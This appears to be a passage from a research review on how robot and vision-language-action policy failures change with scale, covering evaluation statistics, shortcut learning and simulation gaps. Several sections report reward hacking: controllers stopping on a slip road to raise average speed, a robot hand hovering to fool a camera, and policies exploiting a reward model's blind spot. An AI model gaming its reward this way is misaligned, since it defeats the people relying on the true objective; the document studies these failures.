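Steinhardt's main examples of qualitative change from scale were all improvements, but an experiment he ran with two colleagues found some failures. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained controllers on deliberately flawed rewards, varying the controllers' size by two to four orders of magnitude depending on the environment. They then scored each controller on the true reward, which it had never received in training.

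In one environment, cars from a slip road join a busy motorway. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which each car goes as fast as it can but slows down when it gets too close to the car ahead. The network controls the acceleration of the rest. For each car it controls, it receives the position and speed of that car and of its neighbours in front and behind. The true aim is to keep journey times short, but the training reward is the average speed of all the cars, which seems like a reasonable substitute.

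Small networks rewarded for the average speed of traffic learned to merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones learned to stop on the slip road and stay there, which raised the average. For example, if a network controls one of 20 cars and merges, all 20 might travel at 20 metres a second. If it stops, the other 19 might speed up to 22, raising the average to 20.9 even though one car never arrives. As the networks grew, the average speed rose at the same point where the true reward dropped sharply.

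Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards in four environments. With five of them, the true reward fell as the network grew, and in four of those five cases the fall was sudden:

| Environment | Flawed rewards tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Pandemic restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Insulin doses | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Video game | 2 | 0 | 0 |

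Capabilities other than network size also mattered. When the controlled cars could adjust their acceleration in finer steps, they earned about the same training reward, but the true reward fell. A robot with more precise motors could therefore have the same problem even if its network stayed the same.

This is the most direct evidence of a failure that scale creates, because the larger network fails by doing something the smaller one hadn't learned to do. The evidence is limited, though. Three of the four sudden drops come from the same traffic simulator. The merging example is the only case the team reports where a controller's training reward and true reward were negatively correlated, so the training reward was a worse substitute for the true reward than it appeared. In the pandemic example, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions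 low. This counts as a failure only because the true reward includes a political cost that the training reward omits.

The networks were also tiny. The team's example of a trustworthy controller for the merging task had one hidden layer of four units. The size at which a controller begins to exploit its reward evidently depends on the task, so these results are no reason to expect the same failure at any particular parameter count in a VLA.

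The change was hard to detect. Pan and colleagues tried to flag bad controllers by comparing their actions with those of a trusted one. On the merging task, two of their three detectors barely beat chance, and the third ranked a bad controller as more suspicious than a good one 71% of the time.

### Robots that please the camera

None of those environments contains a robot arm, but robots can exploit a reward too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells a well-known case from 2017, in which people watched a robot hand on a screen and judged whether it was holding an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so it only seemed to be holding the object.

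Developers now often replace the human judge with a learned reward model, a network that scores a robot's attempt from camera images and the instruction. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a simulated assembly task in which such a model's score kept rising during training, although the robot never completed it.

That kind of failure is easy to spot from the success rate, but Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found one that does not show up in the success rate. They trained a policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, first with supervised training and then by reinforcement learning. Some runs used scores from a reward model, Robometer, and others used the simulator's own record of task progress.

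| Training reward | Change in success rate | Change in wrong drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Robometer usually distinguished success from failure, because most failed attempts hardly moved anything. But it scored opening the wrong drawer almost as highly as opening the right one. Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for the best policy when training raises the reward but penalizes moving away from the starting policy. The formula multiplies each outcome's frequency under the starting policy by exp(score/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, then rescales the frequencies to add up to 1.

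Suppose that a policy opens the right drawer in 17% of attempts, with a score of 0.6, and the wrong drawer in 14%, with a score of 0.55. The other 69% of attempts achieve nothing and score 0.2. The scores are invented, as is the β of 0.5 used here. The frequencies become 28%, 21% and 51%. Success and the failure that resembles it both become more common, because they replace attempts that achieved nothing.

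Before training, the team also used the formula to correctly predict which of three object arrangements would lead to trouble in a cube-stacking task. Training raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and didn't raise it in the other two.

These experiments compare rewards rather than network sizes. The policy already opened the wrong drawer before reinforcement learning, so training made an existing failure more common. Repeating the drawer task with policies of several sizes would show whether larger ones learn this mistake faster. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for judging robot behaviour, calls the broader question of how far a policy can be optimised against a learned judge "largely undeveloped" in robotics.

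The survey suggests scoring the trained policy with a panel of judges not used in its training. That would catch a policy that exploits a quirk of one reward model. It might not have caught the wrong drawer, because a second reward model in Luo and colleagues' tests made the same mistake.

Like a planner, a VLA that practises inside a world model can exploit the model's accumulated prediction errors, according to *WoVR* (2026). Its successor, *WoVR+* (2026), warns that the policy may succeed in the world model but fail on the real robot.

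Larger policies would not necessarily exploit flawed rewards more. *SpecBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, finds the opposite trend. Strong and weak models alike passed nearly all the tests they could see. The stronger ones did better on hidden tests of the same program, but even the best scored lower on these than on the visible tests. A coding agent can read a description of what the user wants, whereas the network controlling the merging cars receives only positions and speeds, so it has no way to learn that journey time matters. A VLA also receives an instruction, so a larger one might understand "the middle drawer" better, but training could still push it towards whatever the reward model scores highly.

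### From simulation to a physical robot

The main results on network size in BRO, SimBa and the 1,000-layer study all come from simulation, and the merging cars were simulated too. Some of the failures may occur only in simulation. In the video game, a few of Pan and colleagues' controllers exploited a bug that froze their plane at the start of a level while the reward kept accumulating. A physical robot can't use such a bug, but a policy that has learned to rely on one may be useless outside the simulator. Wang and colleagues found that learning speeds differed noticeably even between two versions of the same physics software, although deeper networks did better in both.

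Physical robots also fail in ways that a simulator leaves out. *The Open Ant* (2026) trained 11 policies in simulation and moved them to a small four-legged robot that trails a cable. Researchers had to stop some trials by hand because the cable had caught in the robot's legs. This failure, which was absent from the simulator, happened much more often with less proficient policies.

Transferring walking controllers from simulation to real robots has become fairly routine. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) presents a fast recipe for training such controllers for humanoids. Its speed comes from running many simulated robots in parallel, so the paper doesn't test whether a much larger network would transfer as well.

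The wrong-drawer failure carried over to a real robot arm. Luo and colleagues moved their policies from the simulator to the arm without further training and ran 120 trials of each. The original policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the one trained on the simulator's record in 10.0%, and the one trained on Robometer's scores in 24.2%. Success rose from 10.8% to 20.0% with the simulator's record and to 17.5% with Robometer, a difference small enough to be chance. They then changed the reward by re-rendering each attempt with every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, so that opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. With the same network and this new reward, the arm opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and the right one in 18.3%.

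## Which failures shrink, persist or take over as robot policies grow?

A success rate can hide differences between small and large policies, just as it hid the wrong-drawer failure. Studies that classify failures as well as count them suggest that larger models get stuck on crude errors less often, so a greater share of their remaining failures happens later in the task. Choosing the wrong object is a more persistent problem, and in one experiment ten times as much data hardly changed it.

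### Impossible actions and unfinished tasks

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen3.5 vision-language models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters in two simulated households, VirtualHome (200 tasks) and ALFWorld (134 tasks). The agents choose symbolic actions, such as opening the fridge, and the simulator carries them out. Because the agents don't control motors, the results cover only the decisions a robot makes before it moves, not physical failures such as slipping grippers or jammed pegs.

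At each turn, the model receives the goal and the current camera image and names one action. If the action is impossible, perhaps because the object is out of reach, the model gets a short error message. A task ends when the model reaches the goal, attempts too many impossible actions, wrongly announces that it has finished, or runs out of steps (20 in VirtualHome and 55 in ALFWorld). In ALFWorld, the tasks ended as follows:

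| How the task ended | 4 billion | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1.5% | 6.0% | 26.9% |
| Too many impossible actions | 64.9% | 40.3% | 14.9% |
| Out of steps | 32.1% | 35.1% | 44.8% |
| Announced success too early | 1.5% | 18.7% | 13.4% |

Impossible actions became less common as models grew, like the accidental gripper openings of the small RoboJEPA models. The largest model ran out of steps more often than the smallest, but many more of its tasks lasted long enough for that to happen. Among tasks that didn't end with an impossible action, the share that ran out of steps fell from 43 of 47 for the smallest model to 60 of 114 for the largest.

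Announcing success too early doesn't fit that explanation as well. Among the same tasks, the three models did it in 2 of 47, 25 of 80 and 18 of 114, so the larger models were more prone to it even after this correction. A model may need to track its progress fairly well before it can make this mistake. But the trend was reversed in VirtualHome, the other simulated household, where the smallest model stopped too early in 7% of tasks and the two larger ones never did.

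The drop in tasks that ended with impossible actions also exaggerates how much better the largest model was at avoiding failed actions. In ALFWorld, both the smallest and largest models had at least one failed action in about three quarters of tasks. But after a failed action, the smallest model immediately repeated it 72% of the time, compared with 18% for the largest. The smallest model completed 1% of the tasks in which an action had failed, and the largest completed 26%.

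Recovery didn't improve steadily with model size in every environment. In VirtualHome, the smallest model got stuck in loops of repeated actions in 45.5% of tasks, the middle one in 79.5% and the largest in 9.5%. Comparing only the two smaller models would have made looping seem to increase with scale.

Albinhassan and colleagues designed a method that changes the mix of failures without a larger model. The agent first explores and records relevant facts, such as which cupboard holds the mug. It then searches for a plan, while a formal description of the household's rules blocks any action that isn't currently possible. With this method, the 4-billion-parameter model completed 90.3% of ALFWorld tasks, far more than the 27-billion-parameter model completed when choosing actions directly. Most of the remaining failures, across all three sizes, came from objects that the model had missed or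 recorded in the wrong place, such as a fork that blended into the tabletop. The networks were unchanged, but perception became the main problem because the method had eliminated the planning errors.

### Similar success rates, different failures

*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* classifies the failures of four policies on a low-cost physical arm. ACT is an imitation-learning policy without vision-language pretraining, while SmolVLA, Wall-X and π0.5 are VLAs. The researchers trained each policy further on 100 demonstrations per task and ran 20 trials on each of four tasks: moving a pen, sorting coloured blocks, packing snacks and putting a pen in a holder.

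The paper's text assigns one main cause to each failed trial, but its percentages add up to far more than 100%, so the labels evidently overlap. Adding up the counts for each task gives these totals out of 80 trials:

| Policy | Successes | Unstable grasp | State mismatch | Recoveries from an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 27 | 50 | 52 | 2 of 31 |
| SmolVLA | 26 | 50 | 38 | 1 of 31 |
| Wall-X | 41 | 39 | 24 | 8 of 39 |
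| π0.5 | 45 | 32 | 16 | 8 of 26 |

In a state mismatch, the robot's actions no longer fit the situation. For example, it misses the object but carries on as if it were holding it. ACT and SmolVLA succeeded about equally often and had the same number of unstable grasps, but ACT had many more state mismatches. Success rates alone would not have shown this difference.

The better policy, π0.5, had fewer trials with an unstable grasp than ACT (32 versus 50), even though unstable grasps occurred in more than 90% of every policy's failed trials. State mismatches fell further, from 52 with ACT to 16 with π0.5.

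We can't attribute these differences to size, because the policies also differ in architecture and pretraining, and 20 trials per task is a small sample. No policy succeeded more than twice at the block-sorting task, so that task adds at least 18 failures to every policy's total.

### How a robot can grasp well and pick the wrong object

When a robot has to pick one object out of several, the instruction mainly determines where the arm should go, because the grasping movement is much the same for each object. If the mug is always at the back left in the training data, a policy can learn to reach there when it receives the word "mug", without learning what a mug looks like. This failure won't show up until someone moves the mug.

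In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) tested this in simulation on SmolVLA (450 million parameters) and π0.5 (3.6 billion). The objects were an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a marker pen. They measured how often the arm grasped the named object, how often it grasped anything, and how often the gripper finished within 5 cm of the named object.

In the most revealing test, the researchers trained SmolVLA with each object in three of five small regions of the table, then tested it with that object in the other two. Every object and every region had appeared in training, but these combinations had not.

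| Positions of the objects | Grasped the named object | Grasped any object | Finished near the named object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations seen in training | 44% | 57% | 100% |
| New combinations | 0% | 31% | 2% |

With the new combinations, the arm grasped something in 31 of 100 trials but never ended a trial holding the right object. Choosing at random among the five objects would have made about six of those 31 grasps correct. The policy was probably reaching for places where the named object had appeared in training, and sometimes grasping whatever was there.

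The researchers also varied how widely they scattered the objects. When each object stayed within its own patch of 4 by 6 cm, SmolVLA succeeded in 90% of trials. With patches of 8 by 12 cm, success fell to 37%, but the gripper still finished near the named object in 93% of trials, so most of those failures were probably due to bad grasps. When the objects could be anywhere on a 35 by 50 cm area, position no longer identified each object, and success fell to 2%.

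Ten times as much data didn't solve the problem in this last setting:

| Policy and demonstrations | Grasped the named object | Grasped any object | Finished near the named object |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, 10,000 | 2% | 12% | 4% |
| SmolVLA, 100,000 | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| π0.5, 10,000 | 4% | 13% | 11% |
| π0.5, 100,000 | 6% | 15% | 16% |

Emukpere and colleagues conclude that more data alone isn't enough to teach these policies to follow instructions. The failure persisted, but choosing the wrong object wasn't the only cause. The policies also struggled to grasp objects, so the "robust skills" in the paper's title describe the easier settings better than this one. Neither policy grasped any object in more than 15% of trials. Even with a single object on the table, which removes the need to choose, SmolVLA grasped it in only 15% of trials.

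Too few training steps may also have limited the benefit of the larger dataset. Each demonstration lasts 2.5 seconds and contains 20 recorded moments per second, so 100,000 demonstrations contain 5 million moments. The default 30,000 training steps, with 128 examples each, cover only 3.84 million. The policies therefore completed less than one pass through the larger dataset, compared with more than seven through the smaller one. The researchers also left π0.5's backbone unchanged and trained only its action head. More training compute might have extended the gain from scale, which appears to have stopped.

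### Policies that ignore the instruction

A policy can ignore its instruction even more completely. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested policies trained on the LIBERO tabletop tasks under seven kinds of change, such as a moved camera, different lighting or a reworded instruction. Across ten policies, rewording lowered the success rate by an average of 25 percentage points, the second smallest drop of the seven.

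A small drop may mean that the policy understands the new wording, or that it isn't using the instruction. To find out which, Fei and colleagues gave an empty instruction to OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA. Its success rate hardly changed on the set of tasks that involve different objects, and fell substantially only on the long tasks.

They then changed both the instruction and the goal. In a scene where the original task was to pick up the alphabet soup, for example, they asked for the tomato sauce. Success dropped almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. A policy that follows instructions should behave the same when only the wording changes and differently when the request changes, so the two tests are informative only together.

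The original OpenVLA lost 50 points when its instructions were reworded, while OpenVLA-OFT, which has about the same number of parameters, lost 16. The newer training method may simply have led the policy to stop relying on the words, which the rewording test alone can't distinguish from learning more about language.

A policy can often succeed on the LIBERO benchmark without using the instruction. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a test that replaced every LIBERO instruction with a generic command such as "do something". A version of π0 with the paper's own steering method succeeded on 96.2% of the object tasks, 79.0% of the spatial tasks and 69.4% of the long tasks, but only 5.4% of the goal tasks. The scene often shows which task to do in the first three sets, but the ten goal tasks share one scene, so the robot can't tell from the camera image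 which one to do.

Newer policies score well on LIBERO-Plus, but the scores don't establish whether the policies follow the instructions. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 83.9% success with reworded instructions for a policy with a 4-billion-parameter backbone, but cautions that this doesn't demonstrate understanding of all variations in language. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports total scores of 84.6% for π0.5 and 71.4% for OpenVLA-OFT, but these combine all seven kinds of change in the benchmark.

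The same paper suggests that the connection between the backbone and the action head matters a good deal. Its policy scored 18.3 points higher than OTTER, the existing policy closest to it in size and design. Both keep the backbone frozen, and the paper attributes the gap to the way this connection is made.

Ignoring the instruction is mostly an old failure that the standard tests did not reveal. Researchers found it by running different trials, not by building a larger policy.

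### Shortcuts and causal confusion

In shortcut learning, a network relies on a cue that predicts the right answer in training but isn't the one its developers wanted it to use. SmolVLA's use of an object's usual place is an example. The shortcut fails when the cue no longer predicts the right answer.

Causal confusion is a related problem in imitation learning, in which a policy learns to respond to something that accompanies the expert's action instead of to its cause. Suppose a driving policy's input includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking extremely well in the recordings, so the policy may learn to brake when the light is on. When the policy is driving, nobody presses the pedal first, so the light stays off and the car doesn't brake. The policy's validation action error could still be very low, because the held-out recordings contain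 the same light.

A robot can confuse the scene with the instruction in much the same way. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a VLA of about 5 billion parameters from Physical Intelligence. In the training data, robots clearing a table always put the rubbish in the bin and the dishes in a tub. The instruction caused those actions, but the sight of a dirty table predicted them equally well. The team therefore asked the robot to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub.

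The company's earlier models, π0.5 and π0.6, performed poorly on this request, while π0.7 did significantly better. A second test asked the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when the training data only showed food moving from the fridge to the microwave. For this task, π0.7 needed a separate network that generated pictures of what the scene should look like next. These results show that developers can reduce this failure, but they don't show that increasing size reduces it, because π0.7 also had different training data, a memory of recent images and more detailed prompts.

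### When more data helps and when it entrenches the habit

A larger dataset can weaken a shortcut only if it contains exceptions to that shortcut. If every recording of a dirty table shows the dishes going into the tub, then "follow the instruction" and "put dishes in the tub" fit the data equally well, whether there are 1,000 recordings or 10,000. If 2% of the recordings show something else, the same tenfold increase raises the number of exceptions from 20 to 200. That gives the policy more to learn from, though ignoring the instruction would still be right 98% of the time.

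*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) attributes the problem to the lack of variety within the smaller collections that usually make up large robot datasets, and to the large differences between those collections. Suppose one laboratory films only drawers, on a wooden table, and another films only cups, on a white one. A policy could then identify the task from the colour of the table. More recordings from the same two laboratories would strengthen that link, while a few hundred recordings of cups on the wooden table would weaken it.

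The instructions are also repetitive. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit that found fewer than 2% of the instructions in VLA training datasets were linguistically unique. Training on instructions that rarely vary does little to teach a policy to attend to them.

Shortcuts don't explain every failure, because a policy can still fail to learn the right solution after a shortcut is removed. When Emukpere and colleagues placed the objects at random, an object's position no longer revealed its identity, so relying on position no longer helped in training. SmolVLA still failed to learn the connection between the words and the objects.

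Ai and colleagues tested the value of variety more directly by training one version of π0.7 without the 20% of the robot data that had the most diverse tasks, and another without a random 20%. The first version did much worse on short tasks for which the team had collected no data.

In another experiment, more data made a policy worse. The team ranked its recordings of laundry folding by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. Some models also received labels describing how fast and how well the person had worked. Performance could fall as the dataset grew for models without these labels, but it kept improving for models that had them.

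Each larger dataset also had lower average quality, so this failure can't be attributed to scale alone. A policy trained on an unlabelled mixture learns to blend good and bad ways of folding, while the labels let it learn from both and let a user request only the good one. The experiment measured performance but didn't classify what went wrong, so it doesn't show whether the models trained on more data failed in a new way or made the same mistakes more often.

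### A new skill or a remembered one?

Because exceptions are hard to find in a large dataset, it is also hard to tell what a policy has learned. Physical Intelligence's announcement of its model *π0.7* (2026) describes "the first signs of compositional generalization", meaning that the robot combines skills from several tasks to solve a new one. Its examples include using unfamiliar kitchen appliances and folding laundry with a kind of robot for which the company had no laundry data.

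The best-known example is loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. Ai and colleagues collected no demonstrations of this task. The model couldn't do it from a single general request, but it could when a person coached it through steps such as "open the air fryer". The team then used the coaching instructions to train a second model to give the steps, and the robot did roughly as well with this model as with a human coach.

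The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* questions how new the air fryer task was. Physical Intelligence had found two episodes in its training data in which a robot closes an air fryer, along with some recordings from the public DROID dataset. In a DROID video, a robot arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very similar to doing the same with a sweet potato.

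According to The Decoder, the company replies that those episodes were "quite different" from what its mobile robot did. It also argues that recombining familiar pieces is what compositional generalisation means, and that in practice it doesn't matter whether a skill is new or a combination of old ones. But Ai and colleagues concede that their dataset is too large and varied to say definitively which tasks the model has already seen.

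The company's reply is reasonable if the only goal is to cook a sweet potato, but it is less useful for predicting failures. A policy that has learned how drawers work may also work on an air fryer that opens differently, whereas one repeating a remembered movement probably won't. Removing the air fryer recordings and retraining the model would test this more directly, but it would be expensive, and related recordings could remain in the data.

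The same uncertainty affects comparisons between datasets of different sizes. Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar ones. A tenfold larger dataset is more likely to contain something similar to any given test task. Failures on "unfamiliar" tasks could then become rarer because those tasks have become familiar, without the policy getting any better at truly new ones.

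### Does any failure appear only in the larger policy?

None of these classification studies shows a failure in a large policy that is demonstrably absent from a smaller one trained the same way. Announcing success too early in ALFWorld comes fairly close, but the smallest model made that mistake twice there and 14 times in VirtualHome. SmolVLA and π0.5 both picked wrong objects, and the two models differ in more than size.

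Most of the experiments couldn't have shown which failures shrink, persist or take over as policies grow. The SO-101 study classifies failures but compares dissimilar policies. ScaleVLA varies the size of the backbone, but its LIBERO-PRO results report success rates, not types of failure. Albinhassan and colleagues vary model size and classify failures, but their agents do no motor control.

A fairer test in ALFWorld would start the 4-billion-parameter model from the states in which the 27-billion-parameter model wrongly announced success. If the smaller model makes the same mistake, the larger one only reached those states more often.

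The closest example is still the motorway controllers that stopped on the slip road, but those were tiny networks trained by reinforcement learning, not VLAs trained on demonstrations.

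## How many trials does it take to detect a new failure mode?

A study that varied model size and classified every failure could still miss a new failure mode if it ran too few trials. Most evaluations on real robots are too small to find rare failures. The problem gets worse as policies improve, because the failures that remain are rarer.

### Seeing a failure at least once

Suppose a policy has a fault that appears in a share q of its trials. The chance that a single trial doesn't show it is 1 − q. If the trials are independent, the chance that none of n trials shows it is (1 − q)^n. A laboratory that wants a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once has to bring that number down to 0.05:

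(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q)

When q is small, n is close to 3/q, so a fault that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many trials to find.

| Share of trials with the fault | Trials to see it once | Trials to see it twice | Robot time to see it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 1 hour |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 100 hours |

The last column is based on two minutes per trial, roughly the length of successful trials in Yu and colleagues' charger test, and excludes the time spent putting the objects back. Seeing the fault twice matters because a single occurrence could be a fluke.

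*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) reports that robotics teams usually run 10 to 60 trials per setting. For robotic hands, the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) puts the typical number at 10 to 20. A fault that affects one trial in twenty has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten trials.

A perfect record is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, calculates that 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 83.2%, or about one failure in every six trials.

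### Nine successes against four

To call a failure new, researchers also have to show that the smaller model doesn't have it, or has it much less often. This comparison takes more trials than just observing the failure in the larger model.

In the charger test, for example, the 552-billion-parameter backbone succeeded in nine of ten trials and the 2-billion-parameter one in four of ten. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the backbone made no difference and the 13 successes fell at random among the 20 trials. The successes could fall in 77,520 ways. The larger backbone gets nine successes in 2,100 of these and all ten in another 120, which together make up 2.9% of the total. An equally lopsided result in favour of the smaller backbone is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.057.

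That p-value is slightly above the conventional limit of 0.05. With one more success for the larger backbone, it would have been 0.011. The result is decent evidence that the larger backbone helped, but it is fragile because a single trial can change the p-value that much.

If a laboratory runs 50 trials with each model and the small one never shows a particular fault, the large one has to show it at least six times for the same test to establish it as new (five gives a p-value of 0.056). If the laboratory checks ten kinds of fault, it should apply a stricter p-value limit to each, since every check is another chance of a false alarm. Dividing the limit by ten raises the requirement from six occurrences to nine, or 18% of the large model's trials.

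Failures late in a task are even harder to compare, because a small model seldom gets that far. Suppose a large model and a small one both misplace a cup in 10% of the trials that reach that step. If the large model reaches the step in 90% of trials and the small one in 10%, they misplace the cup in 9% and 1% of all trials, respectively. In 50 trials each, the large model will almost certainly make the error at least once, while the small one has a 61% chance of never making it. A 95% chance of seeing the error in the small model would take 299 ordinary trials, or 29 that start with the cup already in the gripper.

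### Why better policies need more trials

*Physical AI* estimates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each policy, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The same calculation gives about 435 trials each for 90% against 95%, and about 4,700 each for 99% against 99.5%. In the last two cases, the better policy fails half as often. Generalist AI reports 99% success for GEN-1 on several tasks, so a successor would need thousands of trials to show that it had halved the failure rate.

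*RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, runs each policy ten times per task, which leaves an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%. It therefore reports averages over all tasks and recommends at least 100 runs for drawing conclusions about a single task. The averages are more precise, but they can hide a failure that occurs in only one task.

Repeating a trial doesn't always add much information either. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robotic hands, points out that claims about unfamiliar objects should be judged by the number of objects tested. A hundred trials with the same five wide-handled mugs can't reveal a fault that only a narrow handle would trigger.

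### Toyota's blind trials

Toyota Research Institute pretrained robot policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, some from public datasets, then fine-tuned them on single tasks. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) compares these with policies trained on each task from scratch. The comparison took 1,800 trials on real robots and over 47,000 in simulation, with 50 real or 200 simulated trials planned for each combination of task, policy and condition.

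The robot operators didn't know which policy was in control. For each starting arrangement of the objects, every policy ran once, in random order, so a change in the afternoon light would affect all of them about equally. Between trials, the operator rebuilt the arrangement by matching the live camera picture to a stored one. Operators also answered yes-or-no questions about each trial, such as whether the robot had dropped the apple.

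A separate group then rechecked about 27% of the real trials. The two groups disagreed about whether a trial succeeded 2.3% of the time and about the individual questions 6.25% of the time. A fault that occurs in 1% of trials is rarer than these disagreements, so anyone looking for such a fault would have to confirm each case on video.

The pretrained policies did better overall than those trained from scratch, and matched them on a new task with a third to a fifth as much data. Even with 200 trials per task, the advantage was statistically clear on only 3 of 16 familiar simulated tasks. It was clear on 10 of 16 when the Toyota team changed conditions such as the lighting, textures and camera positions. The team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring noise because they run too few trials.

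The team also found no sign of sudden changes as the pretraining data grew. This counts against the idea that such changes are common, but the test was narrow. The smallest dataset contained a quarter of Toyota's own tasks, and the largest contained all of them plus the public data, for roughly twelve times as many hours. The network stayed the same size. The team measured average progress on five simulated tasks, which can change smoothly even if a new kind of failure appears.

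One of the pretrained policies did fail in a distinctive way. On a simulated task that involved turning a cup upside down, the robot never left its starting position in 89 of 200 trials. The policy trained from scratch did much better on this task. A fault this common would probably have appeared within six trials, but only if someone tested that task under ordinary conditions, because it didn't appear when the team changed the lighting and textures.

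The cause may be pauses in the recordings. Some demonstrations begin with a pause before the person moves the robot, and the team found that policies trained on these pauses had trouble getting started. They removed the pauses from the single-task data but kept them in the pretraining data, because removing them there made the pretrained policy more likely to start a task that nobody had asked for. A laboratory that had used only this task to compare this policy with the one trained from scratch might therefore have blamed the larger dataset for a failure that the pauses may have caused.

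More trials of the same network wouldn't be enough, because training also involves chance. Toyota's statistics cover the variation between trials but not between training runs, and a second network trained on the same data might freeze more often or not at all.

### Knowing when to stop

A laboratory that finds no clear winner after 20 trials may run ten more and test again. With a standard test, each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. Testing five times at the 5% significance level raises the overall false-alarm rate to about 14%.

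Sequential tests let researchers check the results repeatedly during an experiment by controlling the total risk of a false positive across all the checks. STEP, a sequential test designed by Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, sets out in advance which running scores justify stopping after each pair of trials. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods.

N-SCORE, a later test by Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, also accepts partial credit. It works like a series of bets that the new policy is better. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1, and after each pair of trials multiplies it by

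1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

Here r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies, between 0 and 1, and ξ is the size of the bet. The evaluator sets ξ between 0 and 1 using only earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore stop as soon as the stake reaches 20. On existing robot data, including Toyota's, this method took up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number of trials.

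These savings apply to comparing the average performance of policies, and they can make rare failures harder to detect. If the test stops after 20 trials, a fault that affects 1% of trials has an 82% chance of going unseen.

A laboratory could instead bet on the fault, scoring a trial 1 if the fault occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the fault affects 1% of the large model's trials and none of the small one's. Nearly every pair of trials is a tie, which leaves the stake unchanged. Even with the largest allowed bet, each occurrence only doubles the stake, so passing 20 takes five occurrences, or about 500 trials of each model. With a bet that large, a single occurrence in the small model would wipe out the stake.

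### What simulation can replace

Simulation is the obvious way to run thousands of trials, because nobody has to reset the objects between them. It can also give two policies exactly the same starting conditions. It is good for finding failures whose causes the simulator includes, such as freezing or reaching for the wrong object. It also tests policies in closed loop, where a policy with low prediction error on recorded data can still fail.

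But running more simulated trials doesn't correct errors in the simulator. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) used Toyota's public simulator and found that it counted 5 of 200 scenarios as successes after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had done anything meaningful. A policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5%. The same five scenarios had this error with every policy tested, so repeating the trials would not have averaged it out.

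In Toyota's own results, policies turned a mug the right way up more often on the real robot than in simulation, although simulation ought to be easier. The simulator stops each trial after a fixed time, but the human operators had let the robot continue. When the team applied the same time limit to the real trials, the success rate was about as low as in simulation. An engineer who had seen only the simulated results could have mistaken slowness for an inability to do the task. A second task, placing a kiwi, also went better on the real robot, and the team hasn't explained why.

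Simulation also misses failures whose causes it leaves out, such as the cable that caught in a walking robot's legs. A compromise is to run some trials both in simulation and on a real robot, then use the difference to correct a much larger set of simulated results. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes one such method, which saves up to a quarter of the real trials when real and simulated outcomes agree closely, but none when they are unrelated. For a new failure mode, nobody knows in advance how closely they will agree.

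### When more robots reveal more failures

Deployment provides far more trials than any laboratory can. A fault that occurs once in a million miles will appear about once a year in a test fleet that drives 20,000 miles a week, and about twice a week in a fleet that drives two million. The larger fleet's engineers may think something has changed, even if both fleets run the same software.

Waymo's driverless taxis drive on that scale. In October 2025, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA began investigating why one had driven around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the investigation, states that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles that July and was adding about two million a week. Partly because of this mileage, NHTSA judged that similar incidents had probably happened before.

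According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the recall two months later covered 3,067 vehicles that would slow or stop for a school bus and then drive on while its lights were still flashing. The software already had a feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, but the behaviour appeared only with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that change, the software began to classify the car as blocking the bus. Waymo knew of 12 related citations, all between late September and mid-November, and no collisions.

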